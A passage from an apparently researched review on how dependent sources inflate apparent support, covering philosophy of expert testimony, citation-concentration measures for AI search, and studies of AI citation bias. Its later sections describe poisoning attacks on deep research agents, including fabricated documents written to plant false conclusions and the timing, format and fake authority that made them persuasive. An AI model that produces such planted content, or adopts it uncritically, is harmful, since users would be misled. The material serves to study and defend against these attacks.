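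2. Once one believer has been counted, a second adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.
3. A blind follower is equally likely to agree in either case.
4. A layperson cannot take it for granted that the experts who agree are not followers, of one another or of somebody else.

The first three premises imply that followers add no support beyond the guru's own word, however many there are. Together with the fourth, they imply that the number of experts on one side doesn't by itself justify believing that side.

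The second premise follows from the rule for updating odds. The first person's belief multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the probability that she would believe it if it were true, divided by the probability that she would believe it if it were false. The second person's belief multiplies the odds by a similar ratio, but with both probabilities calculated on the assumption that the first person already believes the claim. If those two probabilities are equal, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. Someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, or 40%, therefore adds nothing as long as the percentage is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

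He describes two ways a second expert can avoid this. She may reach her belief without going through the first expert, for example by running her own experiment. Or she may start from the first expert's reasons, look for flaws the first expert had not considered, and agree only after failing to find any that hold up. In that case, her belief still depends partly on the first expert's, but she was in a position to disagree.

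Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless and gives a qualified defense of going by how many people hold each view. His argument depends on how followers choose whom to follow. Alves and Posselt retell his example of a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the dispute. If several sensible people who know nothing about the weather believe the forecaster because they know her record, their agreement gives a stranger more reason to trust the forecast, since they may be good judges of forecasters.

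A numerical example shows that Coady is right about this case. Suppose a stranger thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). Cold and warm days are equally common. When the forecaster predicts a cold day, the stranger should be 70% confident in the prediction. If he then learns that a neighbor, who knows the forecaster's record and believes only good forecasters, also expects a cold day, his confidence should rise to 90%.

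Goldman's second premise leads to the same answer. Given the forecast and what the stranger knows, the neighbor is about 64% likely to agree if the day will be cold and about 17% likely if it will not. She is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector, even though she accepts everything a good forecaster predicts. Goldman's second and third premises imply that the follower leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, although Alves and Posselt report that Coady accuses him of assuming this without justification. Coady's example is better understood as an objection to the third premise, because someone can look like a blind follower and still have chosen a leader well.

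The neighbor's effect is limited. She supplies evidence about the forecaster rather than the weather, and a second neighbor with the same knowledge would add nothing more. No number of neighbors could raise confidence above 90%. The belief that it will be cold still fails the removal test, because nobody would have a reason to hold it without the forecast. A follower can therefore add support without ending a single-source dependence.

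How much this helps the majority depends on what followers select for. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds his argument persuasive for climate science, where researchers can judge which of their colleagues are competent. Coady also argues that rumors generally become more credible as they spread, because people tend not to repeat what they find implausible. Alexandra doubts this, because a group with shared false beliefs will find false rumors plausible, as antisemitic communities in medieval Europe did with the blood libel. Research on workplace rumors found that they tended to be accurate and became more accurate, but employees had a stake in the truth and could often tell who was reliable.

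Someone's decision to repeat a claim adds little support unless they can recognize errors and would have acted on them. Even specialists who relied on reviews of the β amyloid claim were poorly placed to judge whether those reviews were reliable if they had not heard of the critical findings. A news editor who runs a press release may have selected it mainly because it was interesting.

### Dependence without copying

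In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady and rejected the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing, at least among people who are equally rational and have the same evidence. Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam on which Anna gives one answer and Beth gives another, which Chad copies. If Chad checked Beth's work, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement adds some support. If he copied her blindly, he was irrational, so the three weren't equally rational. Lackey concludes that neither case needs a special principle about dependence.

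Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from how it struts, and one person judges it from how it moves its head. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. The millions say a particular chicken is male, and the one person says it is female. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree and so count as one opinion. Explaining this seems to require something like the principle Lackey rejects.

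Barnett counts one belief as completely dependent on another if an observer who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. So if Chad checks Beth's answers but never changes them, his agreement adds nothing. But if Beth is right five times in six and Chad finds and corrects half her mistakes, his agreement raises the chance that her answer is right from 83% to 91%. It would raise it to 96% if he had worked alone and were as accurate as Beth.

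Barnett adds that an opinion can be worthless even when nobody could have predicted it. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Anyone who knows Beth's answer learns nothing more about the problem from his. Similarly, two news articles based on the same press release don't become independent because one reporter garbled it. Combining opinions that have already been counted adds no support either. If someone adopts the majority answer of three friends, an observer who knows their answers and how she decides learns nothing from hers. The same applies to an assistant's answer that merely tallies its retrieved documents.

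In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes two kinds of independence. Experts can be independent because they decide for themselves, or because they have different perspectives. In the chicken example, the millions who watch the strut may each decide alone, but they all have the same perspective. Wright argues that both kinds of independence help a group avoid agreeing on an error, because they allow a greater variety of criticism.

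The arithmetic settles Goldman's second premise, and Coady's forecaster and Chad's corrections are both consistent with it. It doesn't settle the third premise, about how real people formed their beliefs, or the fourth, about what a layperson should assume when she doesn't know how they did. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that it is reasonable to assume independence unless there is evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often take their views from a common third expert.

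### What agreeing reports cannot reveal

The choice of default matters more because, as Bara proves, even a careful reader cannot in general tell copies from independent reports by examining them. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the question to the reports already counted, whatever its wording and whoever wrote it. The term refers to Sybil attacks on computer networks, in which one participant pretends to be many.

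His proof uses two identical reports, each right 70% of the time, on a claim that starts out as likely to be true as false. The claim is 70% likely to be true if the second report is a copy of the first, and 84.5% likely if the reports are independent. The reader sees the same two reports in both cases, so any single estimate must be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

A reader can still make a reasonable estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. If copying and independence seemed equally likely beforehand, that probability is about 75% after seeing two agreeing reports. This is slightly below the midpoint between the probabilities for copied and independent reports, because independent reports sometimes disagree, which makes agreement some evidence of copying. The estimate is right only on average, and it depends on knowing how common copying is.

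Similar wording is an unreliable clue that reports come from the same original source. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their text and then counted each group as a separate source. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the reports presented their content differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of separate pieces of evidence behind them quadrupled. Other programs might do better, but no program that uses only the text can work in every case.

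Bara also proves that reports produced solely from one body of evidence cannot together contain more information about the question than that evidence does. They may contain more than the first report did, because one reading can miss something that another picks up. Counting the evidence once can therefore undervalue several readings of it, but counting every reading as a new source lets the apparent support grow without limit.

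Bara tested this with a small language model that read invented memos about companies' revenue. The model had to work out total revenue from several figures, and the memos were somewhat inaccurate. Bara combined repeated readings of one memo into an estimate with a 95% margin of error. When he treated the readings as independent, the margin included the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading but only 26% of the time with 32. When he took the shared memo into account, the figure stayed between 85% and 94%. With 16 readings of 16 different memos, both methods included the true revenue 93% of the time.

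Even the second method was somewhat overconfident, because the model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo. By Bara's estimates, unlimited readings of one memo would have been worth about three single readings if the reading errors had been independent. The errors had a correlation of about 0.72, which lowers that limit to about 1.2. Having more copies of the same model read a document is therefore a poor way to check it.

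Language models also complicate the limit, because a model summarizing a document may add something it learned in training. Bara used invented companies to rule this out. With real documents, a summary could contain new evidence, but the reader would have trouble telling which part was new or where it came from.

A record of where claims came from can show that sources are dependent, but it can't prove that they are independent. Two reports with no recorded origin in common may still share a source that nobody recorded. Two datasets may also sample the same population, or two instruments may suffer from the same interference.

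### Four hard cases

A country's official unemployment rate may come from a single household survey, and newspapers and banks then repeat the rate. The rate would have no support without the survey, so it depends on a single source. That isn't necessarily a weakness, since the survey may include tens of thousands of households. The removal test gives the same result for this survey as for the clinic's count, because it detects dependence, not quality. A large sample reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for a badly worded question that misleads every household in the same way.

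If two laboratories analyze one dataset and reach the same result, the second analysis gives some protection against a programming error or an odd statistical choice in the first, but much less against faulty measurements that both laboratories used. Like the reporters who phoned the same clinic manager, the two analyses should usually count for more than one source and less than two. Lackey makes a similar point about two experts who independently accept a claim after reading the same new book. As Alves and Posselt explain, each expert also draws on her own expertise, so together they support the claim more than either would alone. Both the analyses and the experts' opinions would still fail the test if the shared material were removed.

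Three papers from one trial can be hard to recognize as a single source, because each has its own title and may list different authors first. Suppose a trial of 300 patients produces a paper on the main result, another on the older patients and a third on everyone's health two years later. The three papers are one source for the claim that the drug worked. The third adds new observations, but they are evidence on a different question, whether the benefit lasted. A flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatment would affect all three. If all three papers instead repeated the main result and an analyst counted them as separate trials, she would be treating 300 patients as 900, and her margin of error would be too small by a factor of about 1.7.

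Two witnesses to an accident start as separate origins, but if they talk before giving statements, one may adopt the other's account. The test is whether the second witness would still have said that the car ran a red light if she hadn't heard it from the first. If the police recorded her statement before the conversation, they have the answer. If they didn't, her agreement may add anything from no support to almost as much as a full second report. The conversation could even have helped, if she pointed out mistakes and the first witness corrected them. Discarding her statement simply because they spoke would be too strict.

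### When one source is enough

Nobody can check every claim against several independent origins. As Alves and Posselt note, the philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that being rational sometimes means deferring to an authority. A patient who accepts a competent doctor's diagnosis may be unable to evaluate the evidence for it, and asking friends advised by the same doctor would not help.

A single strong source can also justify more confidence than several weak ones. If a source is right 95% of the time, its report justifies 95% confidence, while three independent reports that agree, each from a source that is right 65% of the time, justify only 86%. Five such reports would have to agree to justify more than 95%. Goldman similarly argues that a minority of experts can outweigh a larger majority if those in the minority are more reliable and more independent of one another.

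Some claims are about what a document says, such as the wording of a law or the results reported in a paper, and the document itself is enough to settle them. Secondary accounts add little support and may introduce copying errors, and an assistant that cites four of them alongside the original makes its answer harder to check. Whether a paper's reported results are true is a separate claim, for which the paper is only one source.

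Relying on one source is riskier when that source has an interest in the outcome. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The assistant could still reasonably use the software company's 40% figure if nothing better exists, as long as it cites the press release once and says who made the count and where. The figure might be enough for the manager to ask for a demonstration, but she would want results from another hospital before buying.

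## How source diversity is measured, and how concentrated assistants' sources are

The hospital manager could trace five news articles to one press release by reading them. Researchers studying thousands of AI answers can rarely do this for every claim, so most studies use a program to count which websites, pages or papers an assistant cited, and how often. Researchers use these counts to calculate source concentration, the extent to which citations come from a few sources. The result depends on the measure they choose, and even more on what they treat as one source.

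### Measures of concentration

Most measures start from each source's share of the citations. If 3 of an assistant's 12 citations are to Wikipedia, Wikipedia's share is 0.25. In the formulas below, *p*ᵢ is the share of source *i*.

The top-*k* share is the sum of the *k* largest shares. It is easy to explain, but it ignores everything outside the top *k* and doesn't show how the total is split among the top *k*. A top-three share of 60% could mean three sources with 20% each, or one with 58% and two with 1% each.

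The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, Σ*p*ᵢ². It equals the probability that two citations picked at random, with replacement, go to the same source. When *n* sources have equal shares, the index is 1/*n*, so its inverse, 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², gives an effective number of sources, which is the number of equally cited sources that would produce the same index. Because the shares are squared, a source with 1% of the citations adds only 0.0001 to the index, so citing a lone dissenting study barely changes the result.

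Shannon entropy, −Σ*p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, measures how hard it is to guess which source a random citation goes to. Its exponential is another effective number of sources, and it gives rarely cited sources more weight than the inverse Herfindahl index does. This number tends to be too low in small samples because some rarely used sources have not appeared yet.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares the citation counts of every pair of sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) defines it as ΣᵢΣⱼ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*), where *x*ᵢ is the number of citations to website *i*, *n* is the number of websites and *m* is the average number of citations per website. It ranges from 0, when every website has the same number of citations, to nearly 1, when one website has all of them.

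The Gini coefficient is easy to misread because it measures how unequally citations are distributed, not how many sources there are. It is 0 for an assistant that cites only one website, and also for one that cites a hundred websites equally often. Greater variety can even raise the coefficient. If an assistant cites ten websites ten times each and then adds 90 websites that it cites once each, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.43, although the effective number of sources (by the inverse Herfindahl index) also rises, from 10 to 33.

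The Gini coefficient also depends on whether researchers include sources that nobody cited. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), which examines how AI agents choose papers, includes them. If ten papers have one citation each, the coefficient is 0 for those ten alone, but 0.92 for a catalogue that also contains 110 uncited papers.

### Ten citations from three origins

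Suppose an assistant answers the manager's question with ten citations, each to a different website. Eight of the pages trace back to the software company's press release. The other two report separate trials at two other hospitals. The table shows how concentrated the citations are when counted by website and by origin.

| Measure | By website | By origin |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 10% | 80% |
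| Herfindahl index | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Effective number (inverse Herfindahl) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Shannon entropy | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| Effective number (exponential of entropy) | 10 | 1.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.47 |

The shares by origin are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.66, and 1/0.66 is about 1.5. The exponential of the entropy is higher, at 1.9, because it gives more weight to the two trials.

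Neither number measures how strong the evidence is. If the three origins are independent and equally reliable, they provide three sources' worth of evidence, however many copies of the press release are cited. Deleting seven of the eight copies would raise the effective number from 1.5 to 3 without changing the evidence. The effective number describes the list of citations, and here its low value shows the manager that most of the list repeats one clinic's count.

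Counting websites does not detect the copying, since the ten websites get the best possible score on every measure. It can also make sources look more concentrated than they are. *Synthetic Sources?* examined 1,078 cited pages from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. A count by website treats them all as one source, though they may report hundreds of separate studies.

A website count also includes pages that don't support the claim. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a search, made hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, for the winner of the match. Google's AI Overview, the summary above the ordinary results, stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim.

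### AI search and ordinary search

Studies that compare AI search with ordinary search mostly count websites or pages. These counts show whether AI search draws on a narrower part of the web, but not how many origins either one uses.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The average AI answer cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 websites, while the average first page of ordinary results listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 websites. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers. Across all queries, however, all six AI engines had less concentrated sources than Google and Bing, as measured by the Gini coefficient, though not every difference was statistically significant. Of the websites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers.

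AI search therefore used a wide range of websites overall but few in each answer. For single-source dependence, the number per answer matters more than the overall range, because a user usually reads only one answer. The overall range is more relevant to what users see collectively.

AI search also relies somewhat less on popular websites. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. The first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in Google Search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Across all sources, the gap between Google Search and AI Overviews was only 1.3 percentage points. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* found that 53% of the websites AI Overviews consulted were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% from the top 100.

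This wider range did not bring in more topics. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* used a language model to identify the concepts mentioned in each engine's output. The AI engines covered 71% to 78% of these concepts on average, compared with 78% for Google's top ten results, and Google's first five results were usually enough for high coverage. Pages from less popular websites may often repeat what popular ones contain, although comparing lists of concepts is too coarse a method to establish copying.

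A few websites can still make up a large share of citations when each answer cites few sources. In *Answer Bubbles*, GPT-4o-mini with web search cited a median of three sources per answer and cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries. Google's ordinary results included Wikipedia more often, for 81% of queries, but as one of nine or ten results. Encyclopedias and other reference sites made up 27.3% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, compared with about 10% of Google's results.

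Many of these studies also measure how much two engines' source lists overlap, usually with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them. Two lists of ten pages that share five contain 15 different pages, so their overlap is 5/15, or 33%. For the same query, Grossman and colleagues found an average overlap of 18% between AI Overviews and Google Search, and 11% between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes all three.

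Ordinary search engines can also have low overlap with Google. On a measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list, Bing's ordinary results were less similar to Google's (0.14) than AI Overviews were (0.23). Two engines with low overlap may also be relying on the same evidence. If one cites five copies of a press release and the other cites five other copies, their overlap is zero.

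AI engines can differ more from each other than AI search differs from ordinary search. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), one website accounted for 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's Chinese-language AI answers. The largest share for any website in Google's AI answers was 6.6% in Chinese and 5.5% in English. The Gini coefficient was 0.895 for Baidu, compared with 0.500 for Google in Chinese and 0.462 in English.

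Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because the ranking of assistants seems to depend on the questions and the measure as much as on the assistants. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Perplexity's 25 most cited websites received 31.6% of its citations, a larger share than for ChatGPT or Gemini, but Perplexity had the lowest Gini coefficient of the three. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which used questions about consumer goods, telecommunications and property between January and March 2026, found a higher Gini coefficient for Gemini than for ChatGPT, the reverse of the order in *Synthetic Sources?*.

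### Pages that recur across related questions

An assistant can cite many websites overall and still return to the same page whenever someone asks about a particular topic. A page's recurrence measures this as the fraction of a set of related questions for which the assistant retrieves that page.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, asked 176 questions in 11 topics. For three deep research systems with public code, pages that the public can write or edit, on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 16.7% (Co-STORM), 18.7% (STORM) and 23.4% (OmniThink) of the pages retrieved. OmniThink retrieved the same product-comparison video for all 11 questions in one topic, which gives the video a recurrence of 1.

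For commercial systems, the researchers could see only the citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but 0.4% of OpenAI's, or three citations in 176 reports. Gemini cited 102 of these pages for more than one question in the same topic, including one video it cited 19 times. Altering a page cited this often can change the answers to many questions.

These figures probably don't represent research questions in general. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov chose topics on which they expected user-written pages to be common, such as product recommendations. Many of the questions were also rewordings of one another, and a good search engine should return some of the same pages for them. The recurring pages also differed between systems. STORM and Co-STORM used the same search service but shared only 37 of the 181 user-written pages that recurred in at least one of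 them.

Recurrence measures how widely a page appears across related questions, but not the page's accuracy or how much an assistant relies on it. It also counts copies of the same text as separate pages. If eight related questions each lead to a different copy of the press release, each copy has a recurrence of 1/8, even though the clinic's count, which all eight copies repeat, has a recurrence of 1.

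### Nine runs of the same prompt

One way to test whether assistants keep returning to a few sources is to repeat a question and compare the papers they cite. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) gave one prompt three times each to the deep research tools of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They requested research articles on decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones for a language model, and on its uses in science. The nine reports cited 157 different papers. Only three of these appeared in every run, and 136 came from only one of the three assistants, which suggests that the assistants were not returning to the same few sources.

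The average overlap between two runs of the same assistant, measured by Jaccard similarity, was 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. Two equally long lists with a Jaccard similarity of 31% share about 47% of their papers, so about half of ChatGPT's list changed between runs, as did about 83% of Gemini's. Romanov and Niederer slightly misread the 31% as meaning that about 70% of ChatGPT's cited papers changed.

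This is good evidence that deep research tools don't always rely on the same few papers, but it comes from a single prompt on a broad subject with a large literature. For a narrower question, such as one about a single company's software, there may be only one study to find. Variation between runs also doesn't help a user who runs the prompt only once. Finally, nobody grouped the 157 papers by the data they used.

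Sources can change while the content stays much the same. When *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* repeated its queries after about two months, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews overlapped, compared with 45% in ordinary search, but the concepts covered remained largely stable. Changes in the web explain only some of this turnover. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time, they found overlaps of 66% for AI Overviews, 46% for Gemini and 78% for ordinary Google Search.

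Romanov and Niederer suggest combining several runs to find more papers, which roughly doubled the number found in their test. They also suggest treating the papers that appear most often as a "high confidence set". That may be a sensible way to find relevant papers, but it gives little reason to think the papers' findings are correct. Repeated runs use the same model and often the same search engine, so they can share the same preferences and errors.

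### A preference for highly cited papers

Assistants that recommend scientific papers may favor ones that are already well known. Several experiments tested this by asking models for references from memory. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) found that the models' choices resembled those of human authors but favored highly cited work more strongly. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) also found that models consistently favored highly cited papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), summarizing that research, reports that the models also preferred recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals.

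The size of the models' preference for highly cited papers depends on the comparison. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that those to real papers had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields. But human authors also cite famous papers more often than typical ones, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people.

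In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by removing the sentences containing citations from 1,746 conference papers on language technology. Six models received the sentences before and after each gap and had to write a replacement that cited the same number of real papers. The papers the models chose had been cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those the human authors chose for the same type of citation. This excludes the 18% to 61% of suggestions that the researchers could not match to a publication database.

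The models also used fewer of their citations to disagree with a paper or contrast it with their own work, between 10.7% and 17.2% compared with 19% for human authors. When the original sentence was critical, the model's replacement supported the cited work in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. The human authors' critical citations tended to go to newer and less cited papers, and the models' preference for popular papers was strongest for these citations.

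A similar preference would have been harmful in Greenberg's network, where the papers with contrary data were rarely cited. An assistant that searches the literature is more likely to find such papers than a model working from memory, but it still has to choose them over better-known ones.

The models cite some papers more often than others even when citation counts are hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the publication years and hid the journals and citation counts. For each prompt, a model saw 30 papers chosen at random and could cite at most ten.

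All eleven models cited some papers more often than random choice would explain, and these were largely the same papers for models from three companies. The 12 most cited papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% when a program chose papers at random. The Herfindahl index was 0.0120 to 0.0157 for the models and 0.0091 for random choice. These values correspond to 64 to 83 equally cited papers for the models and 110 for random choice.

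Eight human experts completed 53 of the same prompts and showed no such concentration. Their 12 most cited papers received 18.9% of the citations, almost the same as the 18.7% expected by chance on those prompts. One expert did 41 of the 53, so the result may not hold for experts generally. Without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were no more concentrated than expected by chance. A shared preference may therefore affect short answers most, because they can cite only a few papers.

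### How many listed sources an answer needs

A count of citations doesn't show whether an answer needs them. *DeepTRACE* tested whether answers need their citations on 303 questions, 168 about contested issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model split each answer into statements and checked every statement against every source the assistant listed. This produced two grids, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other which sources supported it.

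*DeepTRACE* calculates eight measures, most of them from these grids. The table defines them and gives their averages for the deep research modes of five assistants in August 2025. The first row shows the number of listed sources.

| Measure | GPT-5 | You.com | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources listed per answer | 18.3 | 57.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 33.2 |
| One-sided answers: share of answers to contested questions that lack statements for one side | 54.7% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% |
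| Overconfident answers: share that are one-sided and worded with the highest confidence | 15.2% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 0% | 11.2% |
| Relevant statements: share of statements that help answer the question | 87.5% | 45.5% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Uncited sources: share of listed sources that the answer never cites | 0% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 32.6% | 14.5% |
| Unsupported statements: share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 74.6% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 53.6% |
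| Source necessity: share of listed sources needed to support the supported statements | 87.5% | 63.2% | 5.5% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| Citation accuracy: share of citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1% | 72.3% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness: share of all supporting statement–source pairs that the answer cites | 87.5% | 83.5% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 27.1% |

Multiplying the number of listed sources by source necessity gives a rough estimate of how many sources an answer needed. The result is 16 of 18 for GPT-5, 36 of 57 for You.com and 11 of 33 for Gemini. The faster search modes of You.com, Bing, Perplexity and GPT-4.5 listed only three or four sources per answer, of which about two were needed.

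A source can be unnecessary because it repeats another source or because it supports nothing in the answer. Answers from Perplexity's deep research mode needed less than half a source on average. Since 97.5% of their relevant statements had no support in any listed source, and an answer without supported statements needs no sources, this low average doesn't indicate heavy repetition. Gemini's 22 unnecessary sources could be of either kind.

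High source necessity scores can also be misleading. *DeepTRACE* names the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient set of sources, but that algorithm finds the largest set of statement–source pairs in which no statement or source appears twice. If two copies of the press release both support the same two statements, one copy is enough, so source necessity should be 50%. But the algorithm can pair each statement with a different copy, which gives a score of 100%.

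If the published scores come from this algorithm, answers with many statements will tend to score high even when their sources repeat one another. GPT-5's deep research averaged 142 statements per answer, far more than any other system, and had the highest score. The support grid is also imperfect. In a sample of 100 checks, the language model's judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with human annotators' judgments, which *DeepTRACE* calls moderate agreement.

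An auditor could use the same grid for the removal test by merging the columns of all sources that share an origin. *DeepTRACE* treats each web address as a separate source, so someone would have to trace the origins first.

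## When one document decides an answer

An experimenter can reverse the removal test by adding one document to what an assistant can find and checking whether the assistant's conclusion changes. Zhu and colleagues did this with deep research agents, and also varied when the document appeared, what it looked like and who seemed to have published it.

### Planting a false conclusion

The researchers took 100 research tasks from a public benchmark and used a language model to generate a false conclusion for each. One task asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. Its false conclusion is that a new keyword in a chemistry program called Gaussian 23, which the model made up, solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already standard in 92% of research groups in the field.

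The model then wrote research papers, blog articles, news stories and social media posts supporting each conclusion. It attributed them to invented institutions at three levels of authority, five at each level. That gives 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed the later checks. All the documents for a task repeat the same invented figures, so they have a single origin.

Zhu and colleagues inserted these documents among the real search results of DeerFlow and WebThinker, two deep research systems with public code. They ran each system with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The false-conclusion adoption rate is the percentage of completed reports that endorse the false conclusion. Reports that only mention the conclusion, attribute it to someone else or reject it don't count. A language model scored the reports and agreed with human annotators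 on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

The rate was 0% without planted documents, as expected for such specific conclusions. It averaged 54.7% with one planted document. Adding more changed the average little: 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three, 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five.

An assistant has to find a false document before it can adopt its conclusion. When up to three false documents resembling papers were available, the six combinations of system and model retrieved at least one in 72% to 98% of tasks. When they did, they adopted the false conclusion in 51% to 81% of reports. The overall adoption rate is the product of these two rates. WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% overall. WebThinker with Qwen3.5-397B retrieved one in 98% of tasks but adopted the conclusion in only 51% of those, or 50% overall.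 The combination with Intern-S1-Pro was partly protected because it missed the documents in some tasks, and it would lose that protection if they were easier to find.

Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. With more documents, the rate stayed between 50% and 56%. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left web search on. Users who supply a file usually want the assistant to use it, so these rates may not apply to pages that Gemini finds itself. The doubling is still the study's clearest sign that repeating a claim can make an assistant more likely to adopt it.

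### What made a document persuasive

Timing had the largest effect. The average adoption rate was 40.5% when the false documents appeared in the first search results and 44.2% when they could appear only in later searches. It was 85.5% when Zhu and colleagues added them to the end of the last search results, just before the system wrote its report. WebThinker seemed fairly resistant to false documents in the first search results, with a rate of 27.7%, but its rate reached 87.7% when they were added just before writing. Its early resistance therefore probably came from later research that contradicted or crowded out the false documents, not from an ability to reject them. Changing the documents' position within a list of results moved the average by less than two percentage points.

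A document that appears late can mislead an agent even if everything in it is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the agent's. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3, and the effect was stronger when the documents appeared later.

The form of the document also mattered, but the forms differed in length as well as style.

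| Form | Requested length | Adoption rate, open systems | Adoption rate, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 1,200–2,000 words | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog article | 700–1,100 words | 53.0% | 41% |
| News story | 450–800 words | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 120–300 words | 37.5% | 28% |

Longer forms had higher adoption rates throughout. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to paper-like presentation, but a paper can also contain more invented results and takes up more of the text the model works from. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

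Institutional authority gives a cleaner comparison, because the generating model was told to change only the apparent publisher and keep the writing quality the same. In the open systems, the rate fell from 61.0% for high-authority institutions to 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low. In Gemini it fell from 54% to 46% and then to 8%. An assistant can therefore discount a weak source, but that offers little protection against a document that claims a strong one, such as the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center", one of the invented high-authority publishers.

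*DRNOISE* (2026), another benchmark with planted documents, found a similar limit. When the false claim appeared in a trade publication, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 84.0% of the tasks it had otherwise solved. The rate fell to 54.3% when the claim appeared in an anonymous forum post. With an official audit report it was 82.7%, so the trade publication was evidently authoritative enough already.

### Why models adopted documents they had rejected

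Before the experiment, five language models with web access reviewed the 5,933 documents one at a time and judged them all misleading. Three of those models also ran DeerFlow and WebThinker, yet these systems adopted the documents' conclusions in more than half of their reports.

Part of the explanation is how Zhu and colleagues selected the documents. The generating model rewrote any document that a checker accepted, and only documents that all five checkers rejected stayed in the collection. Because unanimous rejection was required for inclusion, it doesn't measure how well the models detect falsehood. Zhu and colleagues also instructed the checkers to search for each document's specific figures and to call the document misleading if they found no corroboration. The study doesn't report how many true documents the checkers would have rejected under the same rule.

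The difference in tasks probably explains the rest. A checker had to decide whether one document was true, while a research agent had to explain how to model an electric field and wasn't asked to check whether the keyword existed.

*DRNOISE* tests agents on 100 tasks that they can solve by combining records such as ledgers and delivery logs. No single record states the answer. When the researchers added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. But the model could usually resolve the conflict when the researchers skipped the search and gave it all the records together with the false document. It then answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly.

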